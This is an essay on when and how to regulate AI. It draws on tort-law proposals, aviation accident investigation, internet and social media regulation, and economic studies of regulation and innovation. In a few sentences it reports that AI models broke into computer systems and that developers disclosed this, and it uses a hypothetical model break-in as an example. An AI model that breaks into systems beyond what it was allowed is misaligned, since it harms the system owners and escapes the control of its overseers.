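If a company could never pay for a catastrophe, a court might charge it for the risk beforehand. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes limited harm that could easily have been far worse, the developer would compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages based on the disaster it risked.

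Suppose a model breaks into a company's computers and does $10 million of damage, and one in every 1,000 such break-ins would lead to a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. Each break-in then carries an additional expected cost of $10 billion that nobody would otherwise pay. If the court adds this to the $10 million in compensation, the developer pays for the risk while it is still solvent and there is still someone to sue. The proposal extends Shavell's argument for higher damages when injurers sometimes escape liability, since a developer would escape most of its liability for a $10 trillion disaster.

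The amount depends on a probability that nobody knows. If only one break-in in 100,000 would lead to catastrophe, the right sum is $100 million, and a court would have little evidence for choosing between the two figures. American law is another obstacle, because courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that the constitution would rarely allow an award of ten or more times the compensation, and the award in the example is 1,000 times. The method also depends on luck, because a developer whose first serious accident is the catastrophe will have paid nothing beforehand.

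Another objection is that companies would have a strong reason to hide their near misses. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed break-ins by their models in July 2026, and might have said much less if each break-in could have cost them $10 billion. Regulators, courts and other developers would then learn less about the danger.

### How aviation learns from accidents

Civil aviation is probably the best example of an industry that became safe by learning from accidents, and it has worked hard to stop people hiding mistakes. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and a co-author calculated the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight. The risk fell from about 1 in 350,000 per passenger boarding between 1968 and 1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a 39-fold drop.

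Under international rules, the purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board carries out these investigations. It is independent of the airlines and of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them. Airlines must report accidents and certain serious incidents to the board immediately. Victims can still sue, but they may not use the board's accident reports as evidence, so the board can speak freely about what went wrong.

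Pilots and air traffic controllers can also report their own errors confidentially. This system began after an airliner flew into a Virginia mountain in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed. NASA, which cannot punish anyone, has collected the confidential reports since 1976. The FAA usually waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation.

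When investigators find a fault, the FAA can order airlines to correct it on every aircraft of the same type, but finding and fixing it may take years. In 1991 a Boeing 737 rolled over and crashed in Colorado, killing 25 people, and investigators at first could not establish the cause. Another 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 132. In 1996 the pilots of a third regained control after a similar roll and landed safely. Their account, the flight recorders and laboratory tests helped investigators conclude in 1999 that a valve could jam and turn the rudder the wrong way. The FAA later ordered airlines to fit redesigned rudder controls to the affected fleet.

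The investigation succeeded partly because the fault caused several accidents, none of them large enough to destroy the industry. Flight recorders preserved data from the accidents, one crew survived to describe what happened, and engineers could test the suspect valve separately from the rest of the aircraft.

Some of this applies to AI. Developers can record what their models do and correct every copy that runs on their own computers. Finding the cause of a failure is harder. An engineer can remove a valve and watch it jam, but a developer often cannot trace a model's behaviour to a replaceable part.

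Learning from accidents also explains only part of why flying became safer. Jet engines became more reliable, navigation and training improved, and throughout, regulators required advance approval for airlines, pilots, mechanics and new designs. Aviation is therefore poor evidence that an industry can rely on correcting its mistakes afterwards.

Both kinds of control failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA certified the aircraft but delegated much of the work to Boeing's own employees. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor caused flight-control software to push its nose down repeatedly. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. That December the agency's analysis projected about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. A second MAX crashed in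 Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people, before regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide.

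## The lightly regulated internet, its growth and its later harms

In the 1990s, anyone in the United States could open an online shop or discussion site without a regulator's approval, whereas Boeing needed a certificate before any airline could fly passengers in the 737 MAX. Defenders of reactive regulation cite the internet more than any other case, because American companies went on to dominate it. Critics cite it as evidence that waiting does harm, since governments are still working out how to protect children on social media.

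### Three decisions in the 1990s

In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a defamatory message a user had posted. Prodigy moderated its message boards, so the court treated it as a publisher. The ruling therefore made a company that never looked at its users' messages safer from lawsuits than one that tried to remove the worst of them.

Congress reversed this in February 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Courts may not treat a website as the publisher of what its users post, and a site may remove material in good faith without losing that protection. The protection does not apply to copyright claims or federal crimes. Section 230 let a small company host millions of messages without paying lawyers to check them, and gave investors less reason to fear that one user's libel would bankrupt the business.

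In July 1997 the Clinton administration published its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce. Its main principles were that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid undue restrictions on online trade, keeping any necessary rules minimal and predictable. As a policy statement, the Framework removed no existing legal duty, but new businesses could infer from it that a licensing scheme was unlikely.

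The Internet Tax Freedom Act of October 1998 stopped most states and cities from taxing internet access, and stopped all of them from taxing online trade more heavily than other trade. It was due to last three years, but Congress kept extending it and made it permanent in 2016. The Act spared small sellers a patchwork of special local taxes. The sales tax advantage of online shopping came mainly from a 1992 Supreme Court ruling, not from the Act, as people often assume. Under that ruling, a state could not make a seller collect its sales tax unless the seller had a physical presence there.

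The internet was therefore lightly regulated partly because of an early statute. This does not fit well with the advice of Dickinson and Frazier, who prefer court cases to new statutes, partly because lawsuits bring out facts about what went wrong. Section 230 cut much of that fact-finding short. Dickinson and Frazier also warn that statutes are "sticky", because businesses grow up around them and then defend them. Section 230 is still in force after 30 years.

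### Whether light regulation explains American success

Thierer argues in *Permissionless Innovation* that these decisions made freedom to experiment the default, which led to American dominance of the internet. Thousands of companies could try out ideas cheaply. Most failed, and nobody in 1996 could have predicted which would succeed. Europe, which adopted stricter rules on personal data in 1995, produced few internet companies as large as the American ones.

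The timing supports only part of this argument. Amazon sold its first books in July 1995, the browser company Netscape went public that August, and eBay opened in September. Section 230, enacted in 1996, may have helped such companies grow, but it cannot explain why they started in the United States. It probably mattered more to later companies whose main product was what their users posted, such as Facebook and YouTube.

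American founders also had more money available. In 1979 the Labor Department clarified that pension funds could invest some of their money in venture capital, and by 2000 venture capital firms were investing about $100 billion a year. A successful website could reach some 280 million people who mostly shared a language and all shared a currency and a federal legal system. The European Union then had 15 members and 11 official languages.

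Public money paid for much of the underlying technology. The Defense Department funded the internet's forerunner, federally funded researchers at the University of Illinois wrote the first popular web browser, and a government grant supported the Stanford research that led to Google. But research was not enough by itself. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at a European laboratory near Geneva, yet Americans built most of the big companies that used it.

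Many of those Americans were immigrants, including co-founders of Google, Yahoo and eBay. Vivek Wadhwa and colleagues found in 2007 that about half of the technology companies started in Silicon Valley over the previous decade had at least one immigrant founder.

China doesn't fit Thierer's argument well. Its government censors the internet heavily and blocks many foreign sites, yet Alibaba and Tencent became giants. A huge home market and protection from American rivals seem to have been enough for them to grow.

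Section 230 does not apply to copyright, which allows a comparison within the United States. Record companies sued the music-sharing service Napster, which shut down in 2001. But a 1998 law protected websites that removed infringing material when the copyright owner complained, and YouTube grew under that law. The European Union gave websites similar conditional protection in 2000, for illegal material in general. Liability rules can evidently decide which businesses survive, but YouTube's growth suggests that a website can succeed without complete immunity.

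Light regulation probably helped the internet grow, especially sites built on their users' posts. It is hard to say how much, because the United States differed from Europe in its investors, market, universities and immigration as well as its laws.

### How social media became hard to change

Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over in September 2006. More than 90% of 13- to 18-year-olds in England and Australia now use social media, according to *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026). Social media is therefore in the late stage of the Collingridge dilemma, when a technology is so widely used that its effects are hard to undo.

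A social media service becomes more useful to each person as more of their friends join, which economists call a network effect. A child who leaves alone loses touch with the friends who stay. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports a survey taken just before Australia banned under-16s from holding accounts. In it, 43% of children aged 10 to 15 agreed that those without social media were missing out, and about 23% of their parents felt pressure to conform to what other parents allowed. Three months into the ban, these figures had fallen to 36% and 17%, which suggests that a rule for everyone can relieve pressure that one family can't relieve alone.

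Companies had also built their platforms around users who typed in their own date of birth, and around advertising that earns more the longer people stay. Checking ages now means checking people who already have accounts. Ofcom, the British regulator, found four methods that can reliably tell whether someone is 16, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom publishes assessment of age assurance methods*. All four rely on photo ID, at least as a fallback, and some 16-year-olds have none. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026) explains that many British adults will not need to be checked, because they have held their accounts for more than 16 years and so must be over 16.

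Users have habits and benefits to lose. *Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health* surveyed adolescents in Bradford, England. More than three-quarters used social media to connect with friends, and more than half used it for education. Nearly half also reported bad experiences, including abuse.

The companies could afford to defend their position. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, spent about $24 million on lobbying the US federal government in 2024. That July the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3, but the House of Representatives did not vote on it before the session ended. Lobbying was one obstacle, and another was the fear among civil liberties groups and some House Republicans that the bill would lead to censorship. All 50 states have introduced their own measures, many of which have met legal obstacles or lost in court, according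 to Internazionale's *I divieti contro i social media funzionano?* (2026).

### The dispute over harm

Children encounter dangerous people and material online. *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026) cites an Australian government study that found 96% of children aged 10 to 15 used social media. About 70% of those users had seen harmful content and about 14% had experienced grooming behaviour.

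Researchers disagree about whether social media has also caused a general decline in young people's mental health. Barnes and colleagues describe the evidence as largely correlational and the associations as often weak. Unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones more, which would produce a correlation even if the phones did no harm. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes that broad reviews have found only small associations, but accepts that social comparison and inappropriate content could hurt young adolescents. Even if the average effect is small, a minority could be seriously harmed.

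Gans's model assumes that full adoption reveals any harm. Nearly every teenager adopted social media, but two decades later researchers still disagree about whether it harms them, partly because near-universal use leaves few similar non-users for comparison.

The companies also knew more about these harms than outsiders did. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee, testified in 2026 that the company's internal studies found much higher rates of harmful experiences among young users than it admitted publicly (NPR, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, 2026). Meta denies the states' allegations.

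### What governments eventually did

| Date | Measure | Full years after Facebook opened to over-13s |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | UK Online Safety Act becomes law | 17 |
| July 2025 | The Act's main child safety duties take effect | 18 |
| December 2025 | Australia's under-16 rule takes effect | 19 |
| August 2026 | Meta settles with most US states | 19 |
| Spring 2027 | UK's planned under-16 ban | 20 |

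The Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risks to children and use effective age checks to keep them away from pornography and other seriously harmful material. Within days of the July 2025 deadline, apps that disguise a user's location were among the most downloaded in Britain. In June 2026 the government decided the Act did not go far enough and announced it would copy Australia's ban.

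Australia's parliament passed its law in November 2024. It requires ten platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts, but it does not punish children or parents. In the ban's first three months, the share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account fell from 52% to 42%, the eSafety Commissioner found. The share using a restricted platform, with or without an account, fell only from nearly 86% to just over 81%, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Most Australian teens still on social media three months after under-16 ban*. The share of parents who did not know that their child had used social media in the past four weeks rose from 23% to a third.

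Barnes and colleagues tested the law by comparing teenagers just under 16 with those just over it, who should differ little except in whether the law applies to them. They found no clear difference in use at the age limit. But they had planned for about 450 teenagers, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 45-point gap in daily use, and only 408 completed the study, so they could easily have missed a smaller effect. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, while it rose among those over 16.

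These results mostly measure enforcement. Half the children who kept an account told the eSafety Commissioner that the platform had never asked them to confirm their age. Researchers cannot learn much from the ban about whether quitting social media improves children's health until many more children quit. Louise Holly, a digital health researcher in Geneva, told Internazionale that it was unrealistic to expect people to change their habits in three months.

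Australia has since doubled the maximum fine under the rule to A$109.2 million and given the regulator power to demand documents and question employees. In October 2026 the communications minister said she expected legal action against five platforms, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban*.

In the United States, the biggest change came through the courts. The states sued Meta over the design of its apps and over what it told the public, and in 2024 the judge ruled that Section 230 blocked only some of their claims. In August 2026, in the second week of the trial, Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years. It also agreed to limit under-18s to two hours a day by default, block them from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent decides otherwise, and accept an independent auditor. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford,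 told NPR that legislators would have struggled to obtain some of these changes. She also called the payment "hardly a body blow", since Meta had earned about $16 billion in its latest quarter.

Meta worried that children would move to its rivals. About $5.3 billion of the settlement therefore depends on TikTok and YouTube reaching comparable agreements, according to Outlook India's *Meta Agrees To Landmark $18 Billion Settlement With US States* (2026). The article's higher total includes a separate deal with Texas. If the main rivals adopt similar limits, Meta's two-hour limit will fall to one hour.

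### Internet security, tobacco and oil

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a frontier AI safety bill in September 2024 and asked a group of scholars for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) drew lessons from the internet, tobacco and energy.

Bommasani and colleagues' internet case concerns security, not Section 230. Engineers designed the early network for a small community of people who trusted each other. Researchers were warning about weak computer security by the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet, lost control of it, and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. The government prosecuted Morris but did not require a safer design. By the time businesses depended on the network, its weaknesses were too widespread to remove cheaply. They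 conclude that governments have an early window in which to build safety into a technology, and that it may close.

Their other two cases are about firms that hid what they knew. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but from 1954 they paid for public statements stressing uncertainty. One executive wrote that "doubt is our product". The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a mild one-line warning on each packet, and weak federal regulation overrode stronger efforts by states. In 1968 a study for the American oil industry's trade association linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's scientists later modelled global warming fairly accurately while the company publicly called such projections uncertain.

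This evidence weakens the case for waiting more than the evidence about early windows does. A government that waits to learn more will learn little if the people who know most withhold what they know. Lawsuits eventually exposed the tobacco companies, as Dickinson and Frazier would expect, but the companies did not settle with the states until 1998, more than 40 years after strong evidence linked smoking to lung cancer.

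Bommasani and colleagues say they are not accusing AI companies of having the same motives as tobacco companies, and that many AI companies support transparency and have published safety plans. They add that developers can test AI in isolation and control its release more tightly than the internet's designers could. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed break-ins by their own models in 2026, which fits the tobacco comparison poorly. But people cannot opt out of AI's effects on society the way they can avoid cigarettes.

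Another limitation of the three cases is that the early warnings in all of them proved right. Governments also hear misplaced warnings, like the one about road dust in 1906.

### A delay that governments could still correct

Some of the damage from social media is permanent. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer who sues the platforms, represents families whose children have died. But the harm did not prevent governments and courts from responding. Nearly 20 years after Facebook opened to teenagers, parliaments could still pass laws, courts could still question executives, and Australia could raise its fines when the first attempt proved weak. Thierer predicts on the Technology Liberation Front blog that societies will "muddle through" as they have with earlier technologies. Social media has so far fit that prediction, though researchers cannot yet calculate how much harm it has done.

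Tobacco followed a similar course but killed far more people. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965 and about 11% in 2023. Climate change is harder to correct, because much of the carbon dioxide already in the air will stay there for centuries, but governments can still limit how much more people add.

Social media was also easier to correct than some technologies because its companies kept control of it. Meta can change Instagram for every teenager in the country within months of signing an agreement because the app runs on Meta's computers. The history of the internet is good evidence that late regulation can work when somebody can still change the product and society is still intact, but it includes no case in which either condition was not met.

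## What studies find about regulation and innovation

To measure how regulation affects innovation, economists usually look for a moment when the rules changed for some companies and measure what those companies did next. Comparing the American and European internet industries can't isolate the effect of regulation because they differ in too many other ways. Studies that count new products tend to find that rules reduce innovation, while studies that count patents give more mixed results.

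### Apps under the EU's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gives people in the EU rights over their personal data. Authorities can fine a company up to 4% of its annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher, for violating it. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter the law took effect. Around a third of all apps left the store within three quarters, and the number of new apps fell by 47%.

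The apps that left accounted for only about 3% of usage, so few people can have missed them. The apps that never launched probably matter more, because developers can't easily tell in advance which apps will succeed. Launches fell by half, and the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by almost as much, 40%. If developers could easily predict success, the lost apps would mostly have been failures. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers will eventually lose about 32% of the value they get from apps, or about 18% if developers can partly predict which apps will succeed.

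Janßen and colleagues put the larger loss at about $29 per user a year, though they give that figure little weight. After the law, the average app requested 1.32 sensitive permissions, such as access to a user's contacts or location, down from 1.42 before. Earlier research valued the absence of one such permission at $0.25 to $2.50 a year, so the improvement is worth roughly $1 to $11 a year to someone with 45 apps. This estimate is also rough, because the count of permissions leaves out anything the law did to protect data that apps had already collected.

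A bigger problem is that the law applies worldwide, to any company that handles the data of EU residents. In the year after it took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers left the store, but so did between 38% and 50% of apps from six distant countries, including India and Japan. In *Response*, Kollnig and Binns (2022) attribute the exits to Google instead. In December 2017 Google announced that it would remove apps that did not meet new technical standards, and almost 117,000 apps disappeared in a single day the following March, before the law applied. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and the number of apps in its store did not drop in a similar way.

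This objection is strong against the figure for apps that disappeared but weaker against the figure for apps that never appeared, because launches also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clean-up did not affect. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in 11 said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Launches began to fall before the law took effect, which could mean that developers were preparing for it or that the market was already crowded. The law probably deterred some new apps, though perhaps fewer than half.

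Data on startup funding show a similar pattern. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) reports that American investors' deals with EU startups fell from around 80 a month in 2014 to about 50 after the EU's privacy law took effect, while their deals at home rose from 200 to about 350. But European investors also made fewer deals with American startups, so the law may not fully explain the decline.

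### American drugs after 1962

The most famous estimate of how much a safety law reduces innovation concerns the drug law that Congress passed after the thalidomide disaster. From 1951 to 1962, companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas in the United States each year. From 1963 to 1970, the average was 16.1.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tested whether the law caused the fall. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to estimate how the number of new drugs depended on prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already introduced. He then projected that companies would have introduced about 41 new drugs a year without the law, and attributed the entire shortfall to the law. He concluded that patients lost far more by missing effective drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, and estimated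 that the net cost equaled a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

Peltzman's equation rests on only 15 years of data, and the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. The equation explains that fall and predicts a recovery. Without the predicted recovery, the baseline would be 27 instead of 41.5, and the drop attributed to the law would be about 40% instead of 61%. Critics have also argued that postwar research had used up the easier discoveries, or that thalidomide would have made companies more cautious under any law.

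A comparison with Britain partly answers this criticism. A shortage of easy discoveries should have affected both countries, but the United States went from introducing 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61 to introducing only about half as many in 1966–71. However, some of the drugs missing from the American count may have reached patients there a few years later, which would mean the law only delayed them.

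Peltzman left the law's effect on drug safety to a separate study, so the 5–10% figure excludes the benefits of any disasters the law prevented. *Peltzman Revisited* applies his approach to recent cases and finds that speeding up vaccine approval in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. Its other case suggests that less regulation does not always mean more innovation. When the United States made it easier to sell generic copies of existing drugs, companies had less reason to invent new ones, though prices fell and consumers gained overall.

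### French companies that stay below 50 employees

A French company with 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties that do not apply to a company with 49. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen, 2023) used this threshold to compare otherwise similar companies and found that the share producing patents drops sharply just below 50 employees.

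Companies of that size might be unusual for other reasons, so Aghion and colleagues also studied how companies responded when demand grew in their export markets. Most innovated more, but those just below the threshold responded much less. To take full advantage of the new demand, they would have had to hire more people and accept the extra duties. This is some of the best evidence that a rule changed companies' behaviour, because the researchers observed the same companies before and after demand rose.

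They also estimate that the rules reduce innovation across the French economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. These estimates depend on their model of how companies grow and compete. The rules reduced only incremental patents. A company with a major invention expects to grow well past 50 employees, so the extra duties matter less to it.

Labour rules of this kind don't address product safety, but the result is relevant to AI laws that apply only to the largest developers, because some companies might stay just below the threshold. That would be a pure loss if the threshold were based on staff or revenue, but it might be part of what legislators wanted if the threshold were based on how powerful a model is.

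### Liability has costs too

Liability, which opponents of early regulation often recommend instead, can also reduce innovation through the threat of lawsuits. In 1990 Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, filed for bankruptcy after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material and had far more money. Large suppliers of plastics and silicone began to withdraw from the whole implant market, which was only a small part of their business.

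Galasso and Luo (2019) compared American patents for implants with those for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995 in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* They left out jaw and breast implants, which the lawsuits mainly concerned. After 1990, patents for the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. Patents by foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere, fell less. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they played no part in designing or making the implants, and patents gradually recovered four to five years later. They estimate that the lost devices were worth at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the value of any injuries avoided.

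The case is unusual because the suppliers risked enormous damages for very little revenue. Galasso and Luo note two broader studies that found the opposite effect. Among large American companies in the 1980s, those with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research. States that made it harder to sue doctors later had fewer medical device patents, perhaps because doctors had less reason to want safer equipment. Liability therefore seems to encourage innovation when a company can reduce its risk by making a safer product, and to discourage it when the easiest response is to leave the market.

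A company that supplies a general-purpose AI model could be in DuPont's position. If patients could sue the company whenever a small medical startup misused its model, it might stop selling to medical startups. Galasso and Luo mention AI as a field where this could happen.

### European patents after three major policies

*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence on the other side. Tomić and Dragičević used a database of 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office to study the GDPR, the AI Act and the European Green Deal, a package of climate policies announced in 2019. For each policy, they counted patents in the targeted technology before and after. They then repeated the count using only patents with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three countries, which they treat as a sign of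 quality.

| Policy and years compared | Patents counted | EU growth, all patents | US growth, all patents | EU growth, "high quality" | US growth, "high quality" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: 2015–17 and 2019–22 | Computer security and encryption | 23% | 47% | 71% | 44% |
| Green Deal: 2016–18 and 2019–21 | Climate technology | 20% | 3% | 21% | 8% |
| AI Act: 2016–20 and 2021 | Core AI methods | 98% | 79% | 127% | 105% |

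EU patents did not fall after any of the three policies, and in climate technology and AI they grew faster than American ones. This rules out the most dramatic claims about European regulation, but a rule can slow innovation without making patents fall. European privacy patents grew more slowly than American ones. They ended up 4.6 percentage points below a benchmark that Tomić and Dragičević built from American and Japanese data, though a gap that large could easily arise by chance.

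The privacy result reverses when the count includes only "high quality" patents, but the test for quality is questionable. A patent shared by French and German companies passes, while one shared by companies in California and Texas does not. The test may therefore measure cooperation across European borders more than the value of the inventions.

The EU also spent heavily on climate technology and AI while regulating them. Spending and regulation rose almost together, so Tomić and Dragičević could not separate their effects. They regard the GDPR as the cleanest test of regulation because it came without comparable subsidies. Europe's record also looks weakest in the GDPR case before they filter for quality.

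The United States has spent 3.6% of GDP on research and development in recent years, and the EU about 2.2%. In their other main result, based on data from 33 countries between 2005 and 2023, they attribute only 1.7% of this gap to regulation, with a margin of error from −4% to about 10%. Fragmented capital markets, the mix of industries and public research funding each account for between a third and a half of the gap. The shares add up to more than 100% because the causes overlap.

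This is good evidence that regulation doesn't cause most of the gap. It is weaker evidence about any particular law, because the index measures how much a country's rules restrict competition in general, not how strictly it regulates privacy or AI. Some of the other causes are also partly legal. For example, Europe's capital markets are fragmented partly because each country has its own company, tax and insolvency laws.

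### Why patents reveal little about the AI Act

The result for the AI Act is the least informative of the three. Tomić and Dragičević date the Act from the Commission's proposal in April 2021, and 2021 is the only year they count as after it. Inventors must have begun much of the work behind that year's patent applications before seeing the proposal, and no company had to obey any part of the Act until 2025.

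Newer data would not solve the problem yet. Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after the first filing, so the database released in February 2026 cannot contain a full count for 2025. Many AI developers also keep their methods secret instead of patenting them. And patent counts do not measure whether a company sells its inventions everywhere. In 2024, Meta and Apple both held back AI products from the EU, citing its regulations.

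### The Porter hypothesis

In the 1990s, the business scholar Michael Porter argued that well-designed regulation can lead companies to innovate enough to offset some or all of the cost of complying. The weak version of this Porter hypothesis is that regulation prompts some innovation, and the strong version is that it makes companies more competitive. Tomić and Dragičević report some support for the weak version and continuing dispute about the strong one. Carbon pricing, for example, has shifted patents from combustion engines to cleaner technology, but this does not show that companies invent more overall.

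Porter did not think all legal pressure had this effect. In 1990 he called American product liability "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation", a line that Galasso and Luo quote.

### How products can fall while patents hold up

The app and patent studies reach seemingly contradictory findings about the GDPR because they measure different things. Janßen and colleagues counted finished products, many of them from small developers who would never apply for a patent. Tomić and Dragičević counted inventions in computer security and encryption, which companies need more of when a law requires them to protect data. The same privacy law could easily encourage a security company to invent better encryption and drive out a free torch app that sold its users' locations.

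A company can apply to sell fewer new products without patenting less. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading makers of medical devices from 1995 to 2020. When patients sued a company over one type of device, it became about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device of that type while the lawsuits lasted, about seven years on average, but its patenting did not slow down. Applications recovered soon after the lawsuits ended, and the devices that companies introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones.

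These companies kept inventing but postponed their products. Launching a redesigned device can help the other side argue in court that the old design was defective. Large companies can wait seven years, but a startup with one product usually cannot, so the same delay might have done more damage to smaller companies that the study did not cover.

The number of products probably matters more than the number of patents in deciding when to regulate. The main argument for waiting is that people learn from using a technology, which they can't do if products stay in the laboratory. But if regulation mostly eliminates near-copies or unsafe designs, little learning is lost.

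### Uncertainty about future rules

A government that delays a rule can cause companies to delay investment as well. A company that expects a rule but doesn't know what it will require has a reason to postpone any investment it cannot recover, just as a regulator may postpone a rule until it knows more. This weakens the case for waiting, which usually treats the absence of a rule as freedom for companies.

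In *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, a short commentary for the Brookings Institution, Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026) reviewed existing research. They found mixed evidence on whether regulation itself reduces innovation, but consistent evidence that uncertainty about regulation does, especially in small companies. They warn that President Trump's order against state AI laws could add to this uncertainty, since companies would not know which laws would survive. They do not explain how they chose the studies, and some of the evidence is only loosely related, such as research on uncertainty about monetary policy.

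The FDA's approval process for medical devices provides more specific evidence. Stern (2016), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first high-risk device of a new kind spends about seven months (34%) longer in approval than later devices of the same kind. She estimates that this delay adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing such a device to market. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* adds that small companies are less likely to introduce the first device of a kind as a result.

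Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, but fell when the FDA published objective guidance on what evidence it wanted. Much of the delay therefore seems to come from the lack of a clear standard, rather than from the time a regulator needs to understand something new. A regulator can set a clear standard without making approval any easier.

Waiting for approval can also use up part of a company's patent term. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes a model in which EU device makers lose income this way. In the model, extending protection for the highest-risk devices by three years raises spending on new devices by about 13%. If that is roughly right, a government could use longer protection to compensate companies for some of the cost of careful testing without reducing the testing.

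Stern's results complicate the case for waiting but do not refute it. The companies she studied already needed FDA approval and were unsure how to get it. A company that can sell its product without approval may face less uncertainty than they did, at least until something goes wrong. Early internet companies were in between, because Section 230 and the Clinton administration's 1997 Framework gave them a fair idea of what to expect.

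AI companies in 2026 have had no assurance about which rules they will face, because American law is unsettled and the EU has postponed some of its rules. The EU's experience shows that regulating early doesn't guarantee certainty. An early rule that legislators keep revising may make planning harder for companies than a later rule that lasts.

### Early evidence from AI companies

Surveys suggest that regulation is slowing AI startups in Europe, but many of these surveys come from organisations with an interest in the result. The App Association, a trade group for small technology companies, published one in October 2025. Nearly 60% of the small European companies surveyed said regulation had delayed their products, and a third said they had removed or weakened features to comply (Jones, 2025, *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*).

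In the same survey, 44% of small American companies also reported delays, although the United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. That leaves a difference of about 16 percentage points, some of which may reflect the GDPR or other laws. Companies also have a reason to blame regulation for delays that had several causes.

Data on what companies did are less one-sided. The startup database Crunchbase lists more than 55,000 AI companies founded between 2005 and 2023. After the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the number of new AI companies fell significantly in the EU relative to the United States. The proposal may have discouraged founders even though the law was still years from taking effect. But the last part of this period includes the investment boom that followed ChatGPT. That boom was concentrated in the United States and would have widened the gap under any European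 law.

Healthcare AI shows less sign of harm. Approvals of AI medical devices, patent filings and venture funding mostly showed no lasting change after the EU announced the AI Act. Medical companies already had to satisfy strict regulators, so another law may have mattered less to them than to startups that had never needed regulatory approval.

Neither set of data covers the effects of the Act's main duties, because most of them are too recent or have not yet begun. Both sets also provide little evidence about frontier AI, which only a few very large companies develop. Those companies can afford to comply more easily than a small app developer can, but a rule that delayed one of their models could affect every business that planned to use it.

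### The timing of a rule and its strictness

Most of these studies compare a stricter rule with a weaker one, or with none. Hardly any compare introducing the same rule early with introducing it late, which is the comparison a government needs when deciding whether to wait. A finding that strict rules reduce the number of new products is not evidence that the same rules would hold back innovation less if they came later.

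*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) examined what happened when the FDA relaxed its requirements for some established types of medical device but not others. Companies then developed more and better technology of those types, and the increase was largest among small companies and those with little experience of regulation. More companies entered the market and prices fell. This shows that keeping strict rules on a familiar product can hold back innovation and keep prices higher. But the FDA presumably chose types of device that it had learned were fairly safe, so the finding does not show that it should have been lenient from the start.

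Regulating a technology earlier could do either less or more harm to innovation. By the time the GDPR took effect, the Play Store had been open for about ten years and held more than two million apps, many built around collecting personal data. If the EU had applied the same law in 2008, developers would have had almost nothing to rebuild, and far fewer apps would have had to leave. But developers might also have launched fewer apps while people were still discovering what a smartphone could do, and nobody has measured which effect would have been larger.

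## Whether learning from failure can work for existential risk

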